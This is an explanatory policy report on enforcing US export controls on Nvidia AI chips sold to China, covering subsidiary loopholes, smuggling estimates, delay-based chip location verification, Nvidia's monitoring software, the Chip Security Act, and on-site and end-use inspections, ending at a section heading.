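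An office may be empty because the company has moved or works at a different address from the one it registered. But a firm that will assemble servers needs a workshop, staff and a lot of electricity, and somebody should have confirmed that it had them before approving it. The reporters did little more than go to the address and ask. If BIS or Nvidia did the same, they either missed the problem or accepted an explanation that they haven't made public. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper she was concerned that neither was doing the due diligence needed to enforce the licence terms.

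An assembler can also be a weak point, even if its customers are trustworthy. The licence may allow 10,000 H200s for a well-known internet company, but a much less well-known assembler holds them all for a few weeks. A laboratory certificate issued before export doesn't help, because it need not identify the chips. The simplest remedy would be for the assembler to report the serial number of every chip it received and every server it delivered, and for the internet company to confirm the list of servers.

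### Chinese companies that buy abroad

Senator Scott opened the December hearing by grouping together "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All three let Chinese companies use American chips, but they break different rules, or in some cases none, and leave different evidence.

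| What happens | Where the chip is | How US rules treat it |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed company imports an H200 | China | Lawful, within the terms of the licence |
| A reseller sends a Blackwell server to China without a licence | China | Smuggling |
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys a Blackwell server and runs it abroad | Another country | Requires a licence, according to BIS |
| A Chinese company rents time on somebody else's Blackwell server | Another country | Falls under the November 2026 rule on remote access |

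*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese companies such as Alibaba could buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in most countries outside China. Officials worried that this had been legal, and they traced the gap to the administration's May 2025 changes to the export rules.

BIS responded with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is located elsewhere. The guidance also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS presented this as a clarification and noted that the requirement first appeared on November 17, 2023.

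The wording affects whether sales made before the guidance were legal. A company that sold Blackwell servers to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia in late 2025 without a licence broke the law if the requirement was in force throughout, but not if the changes of May 2025 had suspended it. BIS chose the reading that allows enforcement against those earlier sales, but its guidance doesn't by itself determine how a court would rule. Prosecutors might also struggle to convict a seller who could cite government officials describing the gap.

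Under the guidance, anyone checking sales has to focus less on where the customer is and more on who owns it. A visit can confirm an address, but finding the ultimate parent requires company registers from several countries, some of which don't record the real owners. A Chinese group can also sell its stake or hold it through a partner. A seller also has to decide what counts as a headquarters when a company founded in Beijing has moved its registration and some of its managers to Singapore.

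None of these purchases shows that an unapproved chip has reached China. A subsidiary that runs its servers in Malaysia may have received them unlawfully, but the servers are still in Malaysia, so counting them as smuggled chips would overstate how many are in China. But a subsidiary would need less help than an unrelated buyer to move its servers to China, because the buyer and the final user belong to the same corporate group and can agree on what the records should say.

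### Estimating how many chips get through

Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten AI chip smuggling schemes, according to Tavenner. The known cases set a minimum for the amount of smuggling. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have used these cases in statistical models to estimate the total.

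Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. CNAS earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because that range is so wide, the middle figure is not very reliable on its own.

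The main difficulty is easy to see in a simplified version of the calculation. Let D be the number of chips in schemes that investigators have found, and h the share of all smuggled chips that remains hidden. The total is then

D ÷ (1 − h)

If every server in the Super Micro case and every chip in the Texas case reached China, the hardware that got through would be worth about $2.66 billion. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, D would be about 66,000.

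| Share still hidden | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 132,000 |
| 85% | 440,000 |
| 90% | 660,000 |

Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and uses 50 and 90 per cent as examples of the share that might be hidden. For the same evidence, the estimated total is five times as large at 90 per cent as at 50. A total of 450,000 smuggled chips would be consistent with these two cases if about 85 per cent had escaped notice. Counting the other schemes would raise the number of detected chips and so lower the hidden share needed to reach 450,000. That share would be higher if some of the Super Micro servers never reached China.

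Nobody can directly measure the share of schemes that stay hidden. Researchers could estimate it by comparing the schemes found by journalists with those found by prosecutors, but the estimate would be too low. Suppose journalists had found eight schemes and prosecutors six, with four on both lists. Journalists would then have found two thirds of the schemes that prosecutors knew about. If they had found the same share of all schemes, there would be 12 in total. This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but reporters read indictments and investigators read newspapers, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimated total. Schemes that are good at avoiding both groups would lower it further.

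The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. US investigators are most likely to find schemes that involve American companies, American banks or shipments through American ports. A scheme that buys servers in one Asian country and sells them in another may leave nothing in US records. Large schemes probably attract more attention than small ones, so investigators may have found a bigger share of the smuggled chips than of the smugglers. The Texas shipments continued until May 2025, but the public didn't hear about them until December, so some smuggling from 2025 may still come to light.

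A chip count also leaves uncertain which kinds of chips were counted. A B300 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 or H200, so the total computing power of 450,000 chips could vary widely depending on the mix.

Even a low estimate of smuggling is large compared with the legal trade. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 were perhaps 80,000 H200s. By the low estimate, smugglers had brought in 132,000 chips over the previous two years. If the true number was 450,000, they had brought in more than five times that quarter's licensed sales.

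## Locating chips by timing their replies

Estimates of smuggling vary so widely partly because exporters seldom get any information about a chip after they sell it. But a chip that is running and connected to a network can reply to a message, and the time the reply takes puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the sender. Researchers call this ping-based or delay-based location verification. It works much better for chips sold to China's neighbours than for chips sold to China.

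### From a delay to a distance

The method adds timing to attestation. The checker picks a server, which researchers call a landmark, near where the chip should be. The landmark sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. If the signature is valid, the checker converts the delay into a maximum distance from the landmark.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so for a round trip of t milliseconds:

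maximum distance = ½ × 200 × t = 100 × t kilometres

Suppose a chip's owner has declared that it is near Singapore, and the chip answers a Singapore server in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then within 200 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be in China. It may still be outside Singapore, because that range also includes Johor in Malaysia and several Indonesian islands.

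The chip spends part of those 2 milliseconds signing, and each millisecond of calculation adds 100 km to the limit. The checker can subtract the shortest time in which a genuine chip could sign, but subtracting too much would make the chip seem closer than it is. This is a serious problem for Tee and Happel's fingerprints, which take about 2.9 seconds to produce. If that time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong.

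With several landmarks, the checker can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented GPUs. For a Blackwell B200, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 km of it. A fit to nearly all the replies placed the server within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested. An older V100 was farther from any reliable probe, and its tightest limit was 298 km.

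Alpay and Alpay discarded one of the 169 probes because it reported a time too short to be physically possible. Its registered location was apparently wrong, and a checker must know a landmark's location to use it.

The probes in this experiment timed a connection to the server's network port rather than a signed reply from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately. The results are therefore good evidence that the distance calculation works on the real internet, but weaker evidence that a particular chip was in the building.

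### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply puts a firm limit on how far away a chip can be, but a reply can be slow for many reasons besides distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. It also reports that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. By the formula, a reply that takes 356 milliseconds could come from up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that reply wouldn't narrow down a chip's location.

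IAPS works through two cases with a landmark in Osaka. A round trip to a data centre in Tokyo takes about 9.3 milliseconds (twice the one-way time that IAPS uses), so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A round trip to Shanghai takes about 48.5 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km. That area includes most of China and all of Japan, so the checker couldn't tell whether the chip was in Shanghai or in Tokyo with a bad connection.

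The owner can also delay a reply on purpose. A delay makes the circle bigger, so it can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be near Singapore, but it can leave the checker with no useful answer. IAPS suggests setting a time limit for each location and treating any chip that exceeds it as unverified. The limit would depend on the location's distance from China. In Singapore it could be almost 20 milliseconds, but Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within 1.4 milliseconds.

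These limits assume that the message travels by fibre. Radio and laser links can be faster, so a very cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 km per millisecond of round trip. The limit for the Tokyo chip would then rise from 933 to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai, and the chip would fail a check that it ought to pass. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expected this stricter rule to cause such failures in perhaps more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem but would require another server.

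The table shows what a server in Singapore could establish at both speeds.

| Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | 75 km | No |
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Not over ordinary fibre |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km | Yes |

### Satellites, internet addresses and phone masts

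GPS is much more precise than timing, with an accuracy of roughly 3 to 100 metres against 10 to 1,000 km, according to IAPS. But GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out, and a chip has no antenna to receive them.

GPS also requires the checker to trust the chip's owner, because the receiver that calculates and reports the position is in the owner's hands. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and cheap to imitate. Civilian chips can't use the encrypted military signals, and receivers that resist false signals need extra hardware that would be hard to fit on an AI chip.

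A checker could instead look up the chip's internet address, or have the chip list nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. These methods work well for phones because most owners have no reason to interfere. Someone hiding a smuggled server would want to interfere, and could do so because they control the server's connection to the outside world.

Satellites might still be useful as relays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests sending the landmarks' challenges over satellite links, or putting landmarks on satellites. The checker would still time a signed reply, but over a path with fewer unknown detours. IAPS mentions a similar idea that uses dedicated dishes at data centres, but knows of no system that works this way.

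### A Blackwell chip in Malaysia

Timing is most useful for a chip that is allowed in one country but not in another. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that smuggled chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor that has legally imported them into a country such as Malaysia. A later check on the chips could be the first sign of smuggling.

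Suppose a data centre in Johor buys 2,016 Blackwell chips in 28 racks of 72. A server in Singapore challenges all of them. The 1,944 chips in 27 of the racks return valid signatures within 1 millisecond, so they are within 100 km of the server and can't be in China. The other 72 don't answer. The operator may have switched off one rack for repairs, or may have sold it. Ordinary breakdowns are unlikely to explain the missing replies. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the Johor data centre would lose about nine chips a year, scattered across its racks.

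The checker would try again the next day and, if the rack still did not reply, ask to see it. Without the timed replies, an inspector would have had to inspect all 28 racks to find this one.

The operator could also ship a rack to China the day after passing a check, so the checker has to repeat it, perhaps weekly. And someone in China may be using a chip over the internet while it is still in Johor. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, similarly objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. He is right that location alone doesn't show who benefits from a chip, but it does show whether the chip has physically reached China.

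### An H200 in China

Timing is much less useful for checking approved chips. A licensed H200 is supposed to be in China, so the checker needs to know whether it is in the right buyer's data centre, and a landmark in Japan or Singapore can't show that. Even a server in Hong Kong that received a reply in 0.5 milliseconds could only place the chip within 50 km, a circle that covers Hong Kong and central Shenzhen. The chip might be in the licensed company's building, in a military laboratory across town, or across the boundary between Hong Kong and the mainland. The boundary matters because, as James reported, most of the chips licensed to ByteDance and Tencent had to stay outside the mainland.

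Round-trip times to two buildings 1 km apart differ by 0.01 milliseconds. Small variations in the network, or in how long a chip takes to sign, could easily hide that difference, so a checker would need a landmark in or next to each approved data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip could locate it very precisely. However, the Chinese authorities would have to allow American-run servers at those sites, and could then physically access them.

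Timing the replies also can't distinguish an H200 from any other chip. The signature identifies the chip, and a registry then gives its model. Alpay and Alpay didn't use signatures, so they needed a separate test. They measured how long each streaming multiprocessor (SM) took to reach different parts of the memory. The H200's 132 SMs fell into two groups of 66, and the B200's 148 SMs into two groups of 74. This test would expose a B200 passed off as an H200, but perhaps not an H100 passed off as one.

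### Chips that don't answer

A checker learns nothing directly from a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method can't detect diversion during shipping and storage, because a chip can reply only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Smugglers often move chips at this stage. The H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong warehouses would not have replied either, for the innocent reason that they were in storage.

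The checker therefore needs a rule for chips that don't reply. A reasonable rule would set a date by which the buyer's chips must first reply, require the buyer to give notice of any long shutdown, and trigger an inquiry if chips stop replying without notice. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would allow regulators to require a report to BIS whenever a check fails. But BIS has few staff to follow up. If it monitored a million chips and 1 per cent failed in a typical month, it would have 10,000 chips to ask about that month.

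Engineers could also design chips to stop working, or slow down, if they couldn't confirm that they were somewhere permitted. Owners would then have a reason to let their chips reply. This is much riskier than timing alone, because a fault in the system or an attack on it could shut down honest customers' data centres. AI Frontiers suggests that making such a feature secure might take more extensive changes to the chips.

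Some data centres have no outside connection, often for good security reasons, so a remote landmark can't reach them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits of these data centres. An inspector could also bring a landmark and time the chips from inside the building, but the inspector would already know where they are.

Chips already sold are even harder to locate. Many of them contain the necessary keys, but the owner has to install the software that answers the challenges. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants to buy more chips from Nvidia would probably install it, but someone running smuggled Blackwell servers in China would not, and Nvidia can't force them to. If smugglers did bring 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, timing would find almost none of them. It would mainly make it harder to smuggle new chips.

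Even for new chips, a skilled and well-funded owner may be able to defeat the check by interfering with the chip, the network or the landmarks. IAPS therefore expects the check to deter most smugglers but not a determined state.

### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed several dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. IAPS called these figures extremely tentative. For 40 servers over four years, they come to between $380,000 and $1.16 million, so the estimated total is about right if the assumed number of servers is correct.

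Later estimates are higher. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer bases this range on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. The low figure from 2024 is still cited as the price of the whole system, but the larger network could cost more than ten times as much each year.

Either way, the cost is small compared with the value of the chip trade. At $30,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy about 420 H200s. Spread over a million monitored chips, it would come to $12.50 per chip per year. The staff who investigate slow and missing replies would probably cost more, and these estimates don't include them.

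### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced the monitoring software that it now calls Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers install a program that sends Nvidia data about their GPUs, including temperature, power use and errors. An Nvidia official said the software would also use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to roughly estimate a chip's location, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. The official compared the estimate's accuracy to that of other internet services.

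Fleet Intelligence is now generally available and free. Nvidia says it runs daily integrity checks, in which each GPU signs measurements of its own state. But the service supports this attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor the H200 and other Hopper chips but can't prove their identity, although other Nvidia software can.

Nvidia's introduction to the finished product doesn't mention timing. It describes "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled as being in the same place. A customer trying to mislead Nvidia could presumably enrol a server in the wrong zone, or not install the program, since the service is optional. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can collect signed replies from large numbers of chips, but as a defence against smuggling it depends on the smugglers' cooperation.

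### Is the method ready?

The argument about feasibility centres on the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some way of detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Timing is one of about four methods the Commerce Department could choose, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the bill became part of the House's annual defence bill in early December 2026.

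The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill in March. SIA (2026) objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

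This is one side's memory of a private conversation, from a politician who wants the bill to pass, but it is consistent with other evidence. Nvidia had already acknowledged publicly that a system for sending limited data, including location, was technically feasible, as AI Frontiers reported in May 2025. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Engineers have also built a rudimentary prototype on H100s, using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks.

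Google reportedly uses a similar method to track its own AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). This suggests the method could work at scale, but Google owns both the chips and the buildings, so it has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nvidia can almost certainly write software that returns a signed reply, and timing the reply is easy, but nobody has shown that the system would work on hundreds of thousands of chips in other companies' data centres, where some owners would try to beat it. The 2025 survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes a middle position, rating ping-based tracking as highly feasible but low in precision, with a timeline of two to four years. According to Transformer, IAPS thought six months might be enough.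 Critics of the bill pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, though a firmware update is enough for a first version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also expects software methods in the near term but says strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

Trade associations want the technology validated at a global scale before the government requires it. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system globally without deploying it. The Commerce Department could avoid this by starting with new Blackwell shipments to one or two countries with a high risk of diversion, and measuring how many chips fail the check despite being where their owners say they are.

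Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest. Six companies that track sensitive shipments signed a letter backing it, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. GeoComply, which sells location verification, argues in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* that export controls could use existing technology.

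### Privacy, security and trust

A timed reply reveals much less private information than critics sometimes suggest. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with the chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". This is true of one reply, but a complete record would show how many chips a company had and when it switched them on, which a competitor would like to know. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private version for future chips. The chip would measure its own distance from a landmark, without identifying itself, and report only that it was in a permitted area.

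The security objection is that any new channel into a chip gives attackers a target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware with built-in official access to private communications. Only one commercial phone included it. The comparison doesn't fit location timing very well, because signing a random number gives nobody access to a customer's data. It would fit better if the government could also disable chips remotely. Software that answers outside messages can still have flaws, and Nvidia has published the source code of its monitoring program so that others can look for them. Nvidia also says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

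Foreign customers may not believe these assurances. SIA warned that the bill could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies", and Transformer says buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters expect the opposite effect in some countries. If the US government could confirm that chips stayed in Malaysia, it would have less reason to restrict sales there. An honest Malaysian buyer might be glad to accept a check that costs a few dollars a year in return for easier access to Blackwell chips.

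A Chinese buyer has less to gain from location checks. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors after American politicians called for such checks, and Beijing has been slow to let H200s in even without them. If BIS made timed replies a condition of H200 licences, the Chinese authorities could refuse the imports altogether. BIS would be taking that risk for a check that couldn't distinguish one Shenzhen data centre from another.

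## Inspecting data centres

An inspector inside a data centre can establish which building a chip is in and what other equipment is there, neither of which can be established by timing from outside China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes physical inspection as feasible immediately, provided governments have access to the sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes inspections as "access-dependent". US officials can get access to sites in China only if the Chinese government cooperates.

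### What an inspector does

Suppose a licensed Chinese company has declared 10,000 H200s in one data centre, which would fill 1,250 servers. A thorough inspection would go roughly like this:

1. **Count the machines.** The inspector walks through the halls with a floor plan and compares the number of servers with the declaration.
2. **Match serial numbers.** The inspector scans the label on each server and looks it up in the exporter's list of what it shipped under the licence. At 20 seconds a label, this takes one person about seven hours.
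3. **Query a random sample.** The inspector picks some servers and has their chips prove their identity cryptographically.
4. **Measure a few chips.** Short programs time the arithmetic and fill the memory.
5. **Look for unlisted equipment.** The inspector opens every room, follows the power and network cables, and compares the site's electricity use with the declared load.

Counting servers can reveal that some are missing, but it seldom shows whether the chips inside are an approved variant. An inspector would notice a GB300 NVL72 rack, but an H100 server can look just like an H200 server from the aisle. Serial numbers distinguish the two only if the labels are genuine. The non-working copies that insiders allegedly prepared for auditors in the Super Micro case would also have passed a count.

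Checking each chip's identity against a registry, or measuring its memory, would expose an H100 sold as an H200. If Nvidia had used firmware to slow down a Blackwell chip, the inspector would have to measure its speed, because the chip's identity wouldn't show whether the limit was still in place.

The inspector might query only a sample of the servers because some may need a restart before they can respond, which would interrupt the customer's work. If 5 per cent of the 1,250 servers contained the wrong chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent did, the chance would be about 45 per cent.

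Electricity records can reveal equipment that was removed before the inspector came. The declared servers draw at most about 12.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the computing halls regularly used 15 megawatts until the week of the visit, the owner would have to explain what had used the other 2.5 megawatts, enough for 250 more servers. Bills from the power company are better evidence than the owner's meter readings.

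### Notice and undeclared sites

An owner who knows the date of an inspection can remove a few unlisted Blackwell servers the day before. Advance notice is less useful to an owner who has sold 2,000 of the declared H200s, because the owner would need to get them back. Borrowing 2,000 other H200s would satisfy an inspector who only counts chips, but not one who checks each chip's identity.

Unannounced visits are more likely than announced ones to find hidden equipment. Suppose the Blackwell servers are in the building for three months of the year. If an inspector makes two unannounced visits at random times, the chance that at least one falls in those months is 1 − 0.75², or 44 per cent. If the operator has a few days' notice, the chance of finding the servers is close to zero.

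The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination" as one way of securing exported chips. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The word "periodic" doesn't require surprise, though the Commerce Department could require it in its own rules.

The bill's wording also limits these audits to the approved destination. A company could pass every audit there and keep smuggled chips in another building, and a buyer with no licence has no approved destination to audit. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. That many chips would fit in seven servers in an ordinary computer room, and inspectors could visit every licensed H200 buyer in China without finding them.

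Nuclear arms control has dealt with a similar problem. Under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) declared the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, then checked each other's declarations by satellite and on-site inspection, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). A satellite can spot an undeclared missile silo, and probably a large new data centre, but not seven servers inside an existing building. The two nuclear powers had also agreed to inspections by treaty, whereas China never accepted the American limits on AI chips.

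### US end-use checks in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its visits end-use checks. Officers can make a pre-license check before BIS decides on an application, to see whether the buyer is genuine. After delivery, they can make a post-shipment verification to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 734.11 of the export regulations as the legal basis for these checks. Those provisions let BIS send an officer, but US law can't give the officer a right to enter a building in China.

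The Chinese Ministry of Commerce must agree to the visit. After American complaints about poor cooperation, the ministry and the US Commerce Department signed an understanding on procedures in April 2004, as FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks* reported. The importer must also obtain an End-User Statement from the ministry for some licence applications, including those for controlled goods worth more than $50,000, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. A server with eight H200s costs several times that much, so the ministry should know about a purchase before BIS approves it.

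**How a check works.** The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerns goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, describes the procedure. A specialist picks a risky shipment or buyer and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then arranges the visit through the US embassy and the host government, goes to the site and collects evidence. The specialist proposes one of three ratings, and a supervisor confirms it:

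- **Favourable:** the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of diversion or another violation.
- **Unverified:** the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find the goods.

Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable because officers found signs of a violation, and 94 unverified because they couldn't reach an answer. The auditors also criticised how specialists chose their targets. Most of the specialists interviewed didn't know about or use the main guidance, and they searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. Checks on licensed H200s should be easier to target, because BIS has the buyers' names.

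An undated Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page lists eleven export control officers worldwide, including two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. The Beijing office also covers South Korea. Axios (2025) reported a worldwide total of 12 in June 2025, when BIS wanted 30. In July 2026, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for funding to raise that to 65. This suggests the number has doubled in a year, unless Kessler's figure includes staff that the earlier ones left out. He gave no separate figure for China, and described enforcement resources as "spread too thin".

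Export control officers have little time for each visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. The officers did about 88 per cent of all the checks. If there were about 12 officers, each made roughly 135 checks, or one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. At that pace, an officer could confirm that a company exists and look at some of its servers, but couldn't fully inspect a site with 1,250 servers.

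**Checks in China.** The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the latest official figures for China. They combine the mainland with Hong Kong and count the post-shipment checks that BIS approved for all kinds of goods.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks approved | Share of exports checked |
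|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |

These shares are small, but most exports are not AI chips, and one chip shipment can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. By July 2026, BIS had cleared only around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. If the ministry agreed, 174 checks a year would be enough for BIS to visit each company every month and still check other goods.

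The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks in the table were still open months or years later. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million, which would buy fewer than 60 H200s at $30,000 each, so those omissions can't have hidden a large cluster. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but nobody had dealt with the results on time. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but objected to their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

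### When BIS can't make a check

China allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022, according to a BIS official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). If so, almost all the checks in the table for fiscal years 2021 and 2022 were probably in Hong Kong.

Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the deadlines BIS then set. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, where suppliers generally need a licence to send it anything covered by US export rules. BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said the aim was "to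 prevent the risk of diversion" when a host government delayed checks (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

The policy made Chinese companies want the visits. Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that affected companies were asking US officials for checks, and that a BIS representative was expected in Wuhan, where some of China's leading chipmakers are based. By December 2022, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, saw a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). BIS had completed more than 130 visits to Chinese companies by early 2024, Caixin Global (2024) reported. The audit's figure is higher, at 238 for fiscal year 2023 alone, probably because it includes Hong Kong and counts checks when BIS approves them.

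The threat works best against a company that depends on other American goods. A large manufacturer could lose access to software and equipment it uses every day, but a front company set up to make one purchase has little to lose. The deadlines also give a dishonest buyer up to 60 days to prepare before any penalty. And BIS may have less leverage over AI chips than it had over other technology in 2022, because Beijing now holds back H200 imports.

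### China's objections

Chinese officials have objected more strongly to verification through the chip itself. On July 31, 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the chip. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked the company to explain the alleged security risks and submit supporting evidence.

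The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features. It also said American experts had reportedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but no test that had found a back door in an H20.

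Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*). This denial doesn't rule out location checks, which don't require remote control of the chip, but the Chinese regulator was also worried about tracking.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that the US government may demand monitoring throughout a chip's life as a condition of export. Visits by inspectors are probably easier for the Chinese government to accept, because its commerce ministry knows when they happen and can stop them. But that control makes the visits less useful for finding anything the ministry or the company wants to hide.

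### Inspection compared with timing

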